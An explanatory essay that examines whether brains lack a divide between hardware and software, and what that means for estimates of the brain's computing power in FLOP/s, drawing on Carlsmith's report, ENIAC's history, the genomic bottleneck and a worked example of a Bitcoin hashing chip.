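# The missing divide between hardware and software in brains, and what it does to compute comparisons

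## Computers, synapses and the usual estimate of the brain's computing power

Comparisons between brains and computers usually rely on an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. A common estimate is 10¹⁵, or a million billion. Forecasters use it to guess when AI systems will match people at a given task, and economists use it to guess how much computing it would take to automate a job. The unit, operations per second, comes from computer engineering, where it describes a machine's speed without specifying which program the machine will run.

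Engineers can leave that open because a digital computer has separate hardware and software. The hardware is the physical machine, and the software is anything people can load, replace and copy without rebuilding the machine, including hand-written instructions and the trained weights of an AI model. A brain may not divide this way. The synapses that hold what a person has learned also do the processing, and they change as they work, so it is hard to say what the number measures for a brain.

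### How a computer runs a program

The earliest electronic computers also lacked a clean divide between hardware and software. Operators programmed ENIAC, a machine at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1940s, by setting switches and plugging in cables, and a program could take three weeks to set up and debug. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, planned to avoid this in their next machine by keeping the instructions in memory alongside the numbers, and the mathematician John von Neumann wrote up the idea in 1945. Engineers call such a machine a stored-program computer. In its usual layout, the von Neumann architecture, a processor fetches both program and data from a separate memory.

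The processor repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the next instruction from memory.
2. It decodes the instruction, which means that the pattern of bits switches on the circuits for one particular operation.
3. It executes the operation, for instance by adding two numbers.
4. It writes the result back, either to memory or to a register (a small store inside the processor), and moves on to the next instruction.

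A processor can perform a fixed list of operations, called its instruction set, and every program runs as a sequence of operations from that list. Giving the computer a different task changes the contents of its memory but leaves its wiring the same.

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do very many multiplications side by side. An artificial neural network is, physically, a large collection of numbers in memory. These numbers are its weights, and they belong to simple units arranged in layers. To run one layer, the GPU reads the weights from memory, multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight, adds up the products for each unit and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. For a single unit with inputs x and weights w:

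output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Computing this sum for every unit in a layer at once is a matrix multiplication. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPUs are exceptionally well suited to this kind of work. The same chip can run a different model with a different set of weights, without any change to its circuits. Developers normally find the weights in a separate phase called training, by adjusting them from data. They then run the model with its weights fixed, which is called inference.

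Each multiplication or addition in the formula is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a set of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon that carries the neuron's own signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through and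 the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the ends of its branches.

At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At chemical synapses, the most common kind, a small gap separates the two cells. The spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, and the calcium can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. This opens channels that slightly shift the receiving neuron's voltage. Release is probabilistic, and the probability at a single release site can be below 0.1 or above 0.9, depending on the synapse.

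Neuroscientists often summarize the machinery of a synapse in one number, the synaptic weight, which represents how strongly a spike is expected to excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. Artificial networks also have weights, but these are numbers stored in a GPU's memory rather than a scientist's summary of a physical structure.

The structure also changes with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Short-term plasticity results from a synapse's own recent activity and fades within milliseconds to seconds. Long-term plasticity lasts from minutes to years, and most accounts of learning and memory are based on it. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Neurons can signal in other ways too, including through chemicals that spread across whole regions and through direct electrical contacts between cells.

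### Building the estimate

The most thorough version of the usual estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its central method counts one kind of event, a spike arriving at a synapse (a "spike through synapse"), and asks how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce what matters about it:

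FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike through synapse

Most counts estimate that a neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, and the whole brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Anatomists cannot easily narrow these ranges. Synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death.

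The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence about the brain's energy use. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. With assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, Lennie's figure rises to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per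 second across the brain.

The remaining step is to convert spikes into FLOP. The lowest estimate is one FLOP per spike. Because a spike either arrives or does not, the computer has nothing to multiply and only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition need not be precise, since one study of synapse sizes found enough variety to encode about 4.7 bits per synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough where a standard FLOP uses 32. A higher estimate accounts for the way a synapse's effect rises and decays over some 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put at 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith sets the upper figure at 100, to cover this and leave a margin for whatever else might matter.

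| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low and high ends of the estimate differ by a factor of ten thousand. The synapse count accounts for a factor of ten and the firing rate for another ten, and better microscopes and electrodes could narrow both. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from the exchange rate between synaptic events and computer operations. More measurement would help there too, but the rate also depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a model has to copy, which depends on what the model is for.

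The product also leaves out any computation at synapses where no spike is arriving, as well as the neuron's "decision" to fire. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each taking one or more FLOP. Firing decisions may matter too, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, because a model may have to recompute a neuron's voltage far more often than the neuron spikes. The simplest models in common use need 5 to 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through different types of ion channel, needs about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is the top of the range. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that firing decisions, and learning too, fit within the same upper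 limit, and says that some of the experts agreed and others did not.

The method is older than Carlsmith's report. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. Nick Bostrom reached 10¹⁷ in 1998 with a firing rate of 100 per second, and Max Tegmark reached 10¹⁵ in 2017 with a rate of one per second. The rough agreement between these estimates is not reassuring, because they all count spikes at synapses and would all be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

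### "Given the right software"

Carlsmith also used other methods, such as scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, and calculating how much computing physics allows on about 20 watts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, "given the right software", and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be needed (below 10%). A single GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020 reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

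This is a claim about what would suffice, so it does not require the brain to do anything like floating-point arithmetic. It also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. Later work has tended to drop these qualifications. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Carlsmith for the statement that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although Carlsmith expressly declines to estimate an equivalent. *More than MACs* (2025) uses a mean rate of 0.7 spikes per second and estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, more than most of the 170 AI chips in its comparison achieve. That ranking holds only if one spike through a synapse counts as one operation on a chip, which is the lowest conversion rate in the table. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) is more careful. It adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s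 as a reference unit but acknowledges that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

Carlsmith's wording about software splits an ability into speed, which the machine supplies, and know-how, which somebody loads into it. The split is real for a GPU, since a laboratory can buy the chip and still lack a model worth running on it. Carlsmith's claim is about computers, so it can use the split safely. The split causes trouble when a reader applies it to the brain, treating 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the speed of the brain's hardware and a person's knowledge and skills as the software running on it. The spikes in the estimate pass through synapses that growth and experience have already shaped, and the estimate gives no reason to think that anyone could keep the synapses and replace the knowledge stored in them. Carlsmith writes in an appendix that telling hardware from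 software "is hard in the brain".

Part of the difficulty is that people run four separations together, and a system may have some of them and lack others:

- Program and machine are separate if people can load, replace or copy the instructions or trained weights and leave the physical device as it was.
- Memory and processor are separate if information sits in one place and has to travel to another before anything can operate on it.
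- Learning and running are separate if the system's settings stay fixed while it works and change only in a distinct phase of training.
- A functional level is separate from the physical detail beneath it if someone can predict the system's behaviour from a description that omits the detail.

A GPU running a finished AI model has all four. A simple pocket calculator has no program that its owner could replace, yet anyone can predict what it will display without knowing anything about its transistors. If the model kept adjusting its weights while it answered questions, learning and running would merge, but the weights would be just as easy to copy.

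## Whether a brain has a program separate from its machinery

If a system has a program separate from its machinery, people can load the program into an existing machine, replace it without rebuilding that machine, and copy it to another machine. Each of these can serve as a test of whether the program is separate. The copied program must produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even if the second machine is slower or has different circuits.

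Computers pass all three tests because of the instruction set, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes as a "stable contract" between hardware and software. Programs run correctly on a processor as long as it carries out each instruction as specified, whatever its circuit design. Intel's x86, ARM and RISC-V are three such instruction sets. IBM relied on the same idea in 1964, when it designed the small and large models of its System/360 to run the same programs bit for bit.

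*Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024) puts the contract in mathematical form. Let σ stand for everything about the machine that a program can see, chiefly the contents of its memory and registers. The instruction set is then a function that turns each such state into the next:

σₜ₊₁ = ISA(σₜ)

Running a program means applying this function over and over. A real chip also has hidden parts that change with every tick of its clock. Two chips can differ in all of these parts and still go through the same visible states. The program is part of the starting state, σ₀. Loading a program means writing σ₀, and copying it means writing the same σ₀ somewhere else, while the function stays fixed. Software therefore needs a part that people can write freely and a fixed part that applies the same function to whatever they write.

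### Machines near the border

ENIAC, with its cables and switches, began without such a fixed part. *Programming the ENIAC* (Shustek, 2016) explains that operators combined an addition with a multiplication by running a wire between the adder and the multiplier. W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on the machine, later compared the process to building a new special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts for every application.

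*Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) reconstructs how a group around John von Neumann changed the way ENIAC was programmed in 1947 and 1948. Adele Goldstine drew up a plan to wire the machine once, so that it would decode and carry out a fixed set of instructions. A program then became a list of two-digit codes, which operators set on banks of ten-position switches that had previously held tables of numbers. Nick Metropolis and Klara von Neumann had 79 instructions working by April 1948, and the first program to use them, a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for Los Alamos, ran to more than 800 instructions. Apart from a new unit that helped to decode the instructions, the hardware was much as before, so ENIAC acquired software because people rearranged the machine. Separating the program from the wiring also made ENIAC slower, increasing the time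 for an addition from 200 microseconds to 1,200.

A mechanical adder has no such arrangement. In one popular design, marbles roll down a board and tip small rockers, whose final positions show the sum of two binary numbers. The marbles represent the numbers being added, but the shape of the rockers is what makes the device add, so making it do something else means rebuilding it.

Single-purpose chips are the electronic equivalent. A phone contains a tiny chip that protects it from excess voltage, and the chip's designers fixed that function in the placement of wires and logic gates. *Putting Instruction Sequences into Effect* (2011), a paper on what it means to run a program, calls it a "misnomer" to speak of executing a program on a chip dedicated to that program's function. The phrase makes sense only if the chip would handle many other programs in the same way. A manufacturer can copy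 the chip's design a million times, but has to build a new chip for each copy.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is harder to classify. It consists of many small logic blocks with switchable connections, and a configuration file determines what each block computes and which blocks connect. Loading a new file changes the circuit, much as ENIAC's operators did with cables, but takes seconds or less. An FPGA need not fetch or execute any instructions, yet it passes all three tests because the meaning of each bit in the file is fixed. Engineers can often choose whether to implement a function in hardware or software. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) calls the boundary "fluid" and quotes the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum's view that hardware and software are "logically equivalent". They can compute the same things, but they differ in how easily one function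 can be swapped for another.

The weights of a trained network contain no instructions either. In the narrow sense, the GPU's program is the code that tells it to multiply and add, and the weights are data for that code. But the weights pass all three tests, and a second GPU loaded with them will give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences. Since they hold nearly everything the network has learned, it makes sense to count them as software.

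| | Load into an existing machine? | Replace without rebuilding? | Copy to another machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC before 1948 | Only by rewiring | Only by rewiring | Only by wiring up a second ENIAC |
| ENIAC after the conversion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it decodes the same instructions |
| Mechanical adder | No | No | Only by building another adder |
| Single-purpose chip | No | No | Only by making another chip |
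| FPGA | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a chip of the same model |
| Trained weights on a GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### "The hardware is the software"

Laydevant and colleagues write that human brains and bodies "are not hardware running software: the hardware is the software." Taken at face value, this puts the brain in the same group as the adder.

Most of their argument, however, is about how strongly the physics of a device shapes what it computes. They are engineering physicists, writing an opinion piece about neuromorphic engineering, the design of chips inspired by brains. They imagine the Lasans, creatures on a distant planet whose ancestors evolved the ability to produce and detect laser light. Light carries signals over long distances using little energy, whereas communication in the human brain uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Lasan brains would not need to limit communication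 to save energy as human brains do, and Lasans might even communicate with each other in the same medium they think in. Hardware has also influenced computation on Earth. The chess machine Deep Blue used an algorithm that suited its special-purpose chips, and the GPU has shaped much of the form of modern neural networks.

These examples show only that hardware influences software. A network designed around the strengths of a GPU is still a file that anyone can copy to another GPU. To show that a brain's hardware is its software, Laydevant and colleagues would need to show that the brain fails the three tests, but they mostly assume it does.

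They also think that some things about a brain don't depend on its physics. They want neuroscientists to identify "physics-agnostic" principles, which would work in any hardware, and they suggest that AI already uses several, such as building intelligence out of vast networks of connected units and learning by predicting what comes next. Chips can therefore use general principles found in brains even if nobody can copy a particular person's knowledge onto them. Laydevant's slogan could be right, and the search for such principles could still be worthwhile.

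### Computing without software

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts that the brain has no software but thinks little follows from this. In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, he considers a mechanical adder and calls the question of which part is hardware and which is software "nonsense". The adder still runs an algorithm, binary addition, and a watch whose gears track leap years runs one too. A programmable chip is a special case because its built-in algorithm is to read another algorithm from memory and execute it. Byrnes groups the brain with the adder and the watch, although its algorithm is far more complicated and nobody yet knows what it is.

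This claim would be empty if everything ran an algorithm, so Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to give it content. About 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal directly with the outside world or the rest of the body. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas, and a much smaller number drive the muscles. Suppose a surgeon removed the other 99.8% and connected the remaining cells by radio to an external computer. Byrnes claims that if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program, the person would be just as competent, and just as likely to survive and have children. The same operation would fail on a spleen, kidney or stomach, because a computer cannot, for example, concentrate urine or produce acid by radio. How much cellular detail the "right program" would have to include is a separate question.

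One reader objected in the comments that other organs are easier to replace than the brain, citing artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps. That is true, but those devices pump, filter and inject, and the thought experiment allows only a computer. A fairer objection is that the brain also releases hormones, which a count of neurons leaves out. Byrnes concedes that the brain is partly a gland but considers this a minor part of what it does.

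The more serious objections concerned the word "algorithm", which the post never properly defines. One reader imagined a knotted wire whose surface repels itself, so that the wire gradually comes loose. Perhaps the wire hasn't run an algorithm for untangling knots, because it physically untangles itself instead of working out how to. But the marbles in an adder also physically move into positions, and people call the result a sum only because they care about what those positions represent.

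Another reader thought that an algorithm implies a description that exists before the machine. Even an adder has a plan separate from the device, because its designer starts with a diagram of logic gates, whereas nobody planned the brain. Byrnes replied that nobody planned the eye either, and it still forms images by the principles in optics textbooks. He expects future textbooks on algorithms to contain the principles by which brains learn and plan. The reader was not fully persuaded, because describing an eye as a machine that bends light according to a diagram seemed odd.

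Byrnes's thought experiment supports the view that some computer could do the brain's job, but it puts no limit on how big that computer would have to be. For estimates of the brain's computing power, this is the most important caveat. Suppose the brain relied on some physical process that an ordinary computer could reproduce only with 100,000 times as much work. The replacement would still succeed, because Byrnes lets the computer be as fast as it needs to be.

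The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the word for a related reason. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) writes that an algorithm in the textbook sense is a procedure made up of elementary operations in a certain order. The planets obey laws without carrying out a list of operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations likewise describe how a neuron's voltage and currents change together. A computer can simulate those changes in a series of small time steps, but the neuron takes no such steps. Byrnes answers this kind of worry by pointing out that algorithms can involve randomness and continuous quantities. One of his examples is Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. This only partly meets Brette's point, because Newton's method still proceeds one step at a time. Brette even rejects the word "machine", because nobody made the brain. In the abstract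 of a talk, *Brains beyond computers*, he defines a machine as something that somebody made for a purpose.

Despite the argument over words, neither Byrnes nor Brette thinks the brain contains a separate program. If a mechanical adder computes sums, then a system can compute without software, so the lack of a program is no evidence that brains do not compute.

### Two readings of a slogan

Philosophers often sum up one theory of the mind with the slogan "the mind is the software of the brain". In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes a literal reading of this slogan from a more modest one.

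On the literal reading, the brain stores programs and executes them. It would need a memory that holds strings of digits and at least one processor in which different strings set off different operations. The programs would be physically present in the brain, as they are in a computer, where an expert can retrieve them and write them down instruction by instruction. The mind would consist of these programs, perhaps along with the activity they produce. People in dreamless sleep would therefore still have minds, just as a laptop still has a word processor when it is off.

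On the modest reading, the mind is the way the brain's computation is organised, and that computation need not involve a program. Ordinary calculators compute without executing programs, and Piccinini says that many neural networks do too. The modest reading is easier to defend than the literal one but explains less. A computer is versatile because it can switch between programs, and the literal reading explains human versatility in the same way. Anyone who adopts the modest reading must explain in some other way how one brain can learn both chess and cookery.

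Piccinini also argues that a computational description can fit a system that doesn't run a program, though philosophers have often assumed otherwise. Cosmologists, for example, model galaxies with cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), but nobody supposes that galaxies run software. Likewise, even if an AI program matched a person at every task, that would not show that the person's brain runs a program. Only research on the brain itself could show that it has the memory and processor that the literal reading requires.

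Critics of the comparison between brains and computers tend to take it literally and picture a machine that loads a program and executes it step by step, as The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* observed. Brette's criticism is of this kind. It holds that something in the brain is a program only if people can change it arbitrarily while something else stays fixed and acts on it. Brette doubts that the brain has a fixed part, because a living organism continually rebuilds its own structure, including its synapses.

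### Is the genome the brain's program?

The genome looks promising at first. It is a string of symbols, cells copy it very accurately, and it exists before the brain does. But it is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, sets out the numbers. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters, which is worth 2 bits, so the genome can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. To specify where one of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections goes, a list would have to pick out one neuron from about 10¹¹:

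log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits per synapse

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460,000 gigabytes

This figure, which excludes the strengths of the synapses, is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every letter described the brain's wiring. Other ways of counting give different ratios but the same conclusion. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which makes the brain's total about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses 64-bit numbers to identify neurons and gets 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits, about two million times the genome's capacity.

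Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain. Such rules can be very short, and "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Some animals do not face the bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room for a complete wiring table, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same connections.

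Rules can also produce quite specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a "genomic" network with about 2,000 parameters to generate those weights. The genomic network received labels for two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them, loosely imitating the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The researchers repeatedly used each network to improve the other.

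With no further training, the generated network identified 94% of new digits correctly. Full training reached about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to the level of guessing, so the success depended on which neurons connected to which. A genomic network that compressed the weights 1,038-fold still produced a score of 79%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) obtained a similar result with recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. These results make it plausible that a short set of rules could specify innate skills. They leave open how much of a human brain such rules could specify, because the compression ratios are far smaller than the brain's 600,000 and the digit network had an easy task.

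The size argument is limited because short programs can produce enormous outputs, so the genome could be too small to list the brain's connections and still be a program for building them. The three tests are more informative. Biologists can replace the nucleus of an animal's egg with one from another animal's cell, and the egg then develops according to the new genome. The genome therefore behaves rather like software for a cell, but not for a finished brain. A new genome in an adult's neurons would change which proteins they make, but it would not install the donor's skills or memories. Copying a genome produces something like an identical twin, who has to grow a brain and learn everything separately. As a program for the brain, the genome fails the loading and replacement tests, and it passes the copying test only in the way that a chip's design does, by producing another device.

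Brette's 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, raises a further objection to the idea that evolution programs the brain through the genome. A programmer writes instructions with a goal in mind, whereas natural selection preserves some random changes and removes others. Those changes also tend to be unspecific. A mutation might lead to a larger brain, but it would not normally add a connection between two particular neurons.

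### Synaptic weights

An artificial network's weights count as software, but the brain's synaptic weights differ from them because no part of the brain can accept a file of synaptic strengths and set its 10¹⁴ synapses to match. Synaptic weights hold much of what a person has learned, and they differ between people. Learning changes them only through the brain's own processes and only in response to what happens to the animal. Brette gives the example of a cat, which cannot program itself to play chess. Someone with impossibly fine tools might rewire the cat's brain so that it could play, but this would mean rebuilding the brain's machinery.

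Copying also fails because human brains do not match neuron for neuron. A weight file works on a second GPU because that GPU puts each number in the corresponding place. A list of synaptic strengths from one *C. elegans* worm would make sense in another, since their neurons correspond. Most entries on a list from a human brain would have no corresponding synapse in another person's brain. Even with a perfect match, the same strengths might work differently in neurons with slightly different thresholds or shapes. Some AI researchers use the term "mortal computation" for this kind of learning, whose results work only on the device that did the learning.

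Brette gives another reason for denying that the weights are a program. In a computer model of a network, the modeller decides what stays fixed during a run, and usually fixes the weights while letting the activity of the neurons change. In a brain both change, so nothing corresponds to the modeller's distinction. This is correct, but it is a weaker objection than the one about access, since the weights of an AI model that learns while in use also change and are still easy to copy. The brain's weights would fail all three tests even if they never changed, because nobody can read them out or write them in, and because another brain has no matching places to put them. Whether learning amounts to the brain rewriting its own program is a separate question.

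### Ongoing activity and chemical signals

A brain can also change what it does without changing its wiring. The best-known example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond, can make this circuit produce several rhythms. Some neurons even switch from one rhythm to another. Human brains also use neuromodulators, including dopamine and serotonin, and some drugs act on the same receptors. Byrnes mentions psychedelics, which can transform a person's perceptions and beliefs within hours.

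Neuromodulation is the closest thing inside the brain to running different programs on the same hardware. A neuromodulator can enter a circuit and change its behaviour in seconds or minutes, and another can replace it once it washes out. In a limited sense, neuromodulators pass the loading and replacement tests. They also seem to pass the copying test, since the same chemical can have a similar effect in another animal of the same species.

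However, the chemical carries very little information. It selects one of the behaviours the circuit can already produce, as the dial on a washing machine selects a cycle. The details of each behaviour are in the neurons, their receptors and their connections, so no mixture of chemicals could make the stomach circuit do something it lacks the machinery for. The second animal responds in the same way because it has grown the same circuit.

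Patterns of spikes can carry much more. While a person keeps a phone number in mind or follows a temporary rule in a game, ongoing activity helps to hold the information, and a new number can replace the old one almost at once. Activity can therefore also be loaded and replaced, at least through the senses. It cannot be copied directly from one brain to another, because the effect of a pattern of spikes depends on the connections of the brain it occurs in. Ongoing activity is more like the numbers in a computer's registers than the programs on its disk, because lasting knowledge can survive without it. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply for heart operations that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake up with their old memories and skills.

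### Instructions in language

Language meets the tests best. A cook can learn a new recipe without anyone operating on their brain, switch to another, and pass a recipe on to a friend, who will make roughly the same dish. Brette, who otherwise denies that brains are programmable, accepts that an educated person can be a computer in a trivial sense, because they can follow a series of instructions, such as the steps of long multiplication. In the seventeenth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations.

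Instructions in language therefore pass all three tests, with some allowance for mistakes and differences of interpretation. The words and basic skills that the speaker and listener share are something like an instruction set. "Whisk the egg whites" works only for someone who already knows how to whisk. But most of those basic skills cannot be passed on in words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle or recognise a face from a written description alone. A beginner may start from instructions, but practice builds a skill in the synapses that the beginner cannot pass on as text.

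Speech is also much too slow to convey what a brain contains. Even at a generous 100 bits per second, reading out the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in Zador's estimate of the brain's wiring would take more than a million years. And following instructions is only one of the things a brain does. Brette objects that comparing brains to computers means treating all perception, decision and movement as if they were made of the steps that educated people go through when they calculate.

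A person following written instructions is in some ways like ENIAC after 1948, which could execute programs because of how its parts were arranged, but was slower as a result. The slowdown is far greater for a person. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes 16 single-digit multiplications and a similar number of additions, and most people need about a minute. That is less than one instruction per second, while by Carlsmith's figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes pass through the brain's synapses every second.

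## What an operations-per-second figure can mean for a machine without software

A chip's FLOP/s rating describes how fast it does arithmetic that somebody else has chosen. The nearest equivalent for a brain is a person's speed at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, but nobody quotes that as the brain's computing power. The usual figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes from counting spikes at synapses, and nobody chose what those spikes would do.

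This suggests that a brain has no FLOP/s rating in the chip maker's sense. The argument has three premises:

1. A FLOP/s rating is a capacity, which any program may use well or badly.
2. A machine that cannot take a new program has no such capacity, only the work it does.
3. A brain cannot take a new program.

If brains have no divide between hardware and software, "the brain's FLOP/s" must mean something other than a hardware rating. It might mean how much computation the brain does per second, how much a computer would need to do to simulate the brain, or how much it would need to do to match the brain's results by any method.

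### Capacity and work

Engineers calculate a FLOP/s rating without reference to any program. Nvidia's V100, the $10,000 GPU in Carlsmith's comparison, has 640 units for matrix arithmetic. Each can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick of a clock that ticks about 1.53 billion times a second:

640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The rating stays the same whether the owner runs an excellent model, a useless one or nothing at all.

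A chip's operations-per-second rating is an upper limit that only suitable programs approach. A word processor barely uses the floating-point units, and even a program full of multiplications can leave most of them idle if each multiplication needs a new number from memory. The rating is still a property of the chip, independent of the program it is running.

A machine with one fixed job can have spare capacity, but only for more of the same job. For example, a pump that can move 50 litres a minute may be moving only 20. Such a machine can be rated in units of what it does, but it has no reserve of general-purpose operations that its owner could assign to something else.

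Physics might seem to offer a capacity that does not depend on programs. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Carlsmith uses it to calculate how many bits a 20-watt brain could erase:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Landauer's principle sets an upper limit on how many bits anything that gives off heat could be erasing. The limit for a 2,000-watt kettle is nearly a hundred times the limit for a brain. Converting erased bits into FLOP/s also requires assuming that the brain uses at least the minimum energy needed to erase one bit on anything a single FLOP could replace. Carlsmith finds this plausible, as did some of the physicists he consulted, but it is a claim about how brains work and does not follow from Landauer's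 principle.

The remaining premise is that a brain cannot take a new program. Instructions in language are an exception, because people can use them to give another person arithmetic to do, but the person does it far too slowly to matter here. Some people think the brain's ability to rewire itself is a second, much larger exception.

### A chip that only hashes

The three other meanings are easiest to tell apart in a machine that people understand completely. Bitcoin miners use chips that only compute hashes. A hash is a fixed-length string of bits that looks random but depends on every bit of the input. The miners try one input after another until they find one whose hash is a small enough number. The chip's circuits are permanent, so it is like the mechanical adder, only much faster.

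An invented hashing chip, with realistic round numbers, has a billion transistors and a clock that ticks 500 million times a second. Each of its 200 identical circuits finishes one hash per tick, so the chip produces 10¹¹ hashes per second. It performs no floating-point operations, because hashing consists of adding whole numbers and shuffling and combining bits. If "FLOP/s" means the floating-point work the chip does, the figure is zero.

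Matching its results means running a program that computes the same hashes. Bitcoin's hash takes roughly 4,000 simple operations on 32-bit whole numbers, so the program needs 4 × 10¹⁴ of them per second. These are not FLOP either. A computer with nothing but floating-point units would have to treat each bit as the number 0 or 1. To combine two bits with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when they differ, it could calculate

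a + b − 2ab

which takes four FLOP per bit, or 128 for a 32-bit word. At about 100 FLOP for each whole-number operation, matching the chip would take around 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Simulating the chip means following its transistors. If each transistor takes one FLOP per tick to simulate, the total is 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁸, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Real simulations can take far more computation. Carlsmith mentions a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, that used about a million ticks of a modern computer's clock for each tick of the original. The 6502 had only about 3,500 transistors, so that is roughly 300 modern ticks per transistor for each original tick.

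| Meaning of the figure | Result for the hashing chip |
|---|---|
| Work done | 10¹¹ hashes per second, and no FLOP |
| Cost of matching its results | 4 × 10¹⁴ whole-number operations per second, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Cost of simulating it | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more |
| Operations available for another task | None |

The computation needed to match or simulate the chip also depends on things outside it. If a mathematician discovered a shortcut for computing the hash, matching the chip would take less computation, although the chip would be the same. A better simulator would likewise reduce the computation needed to simulate it. However large these numbers are, the chip's owner cannot use it for other tasks, such as adding up a shopping bill.

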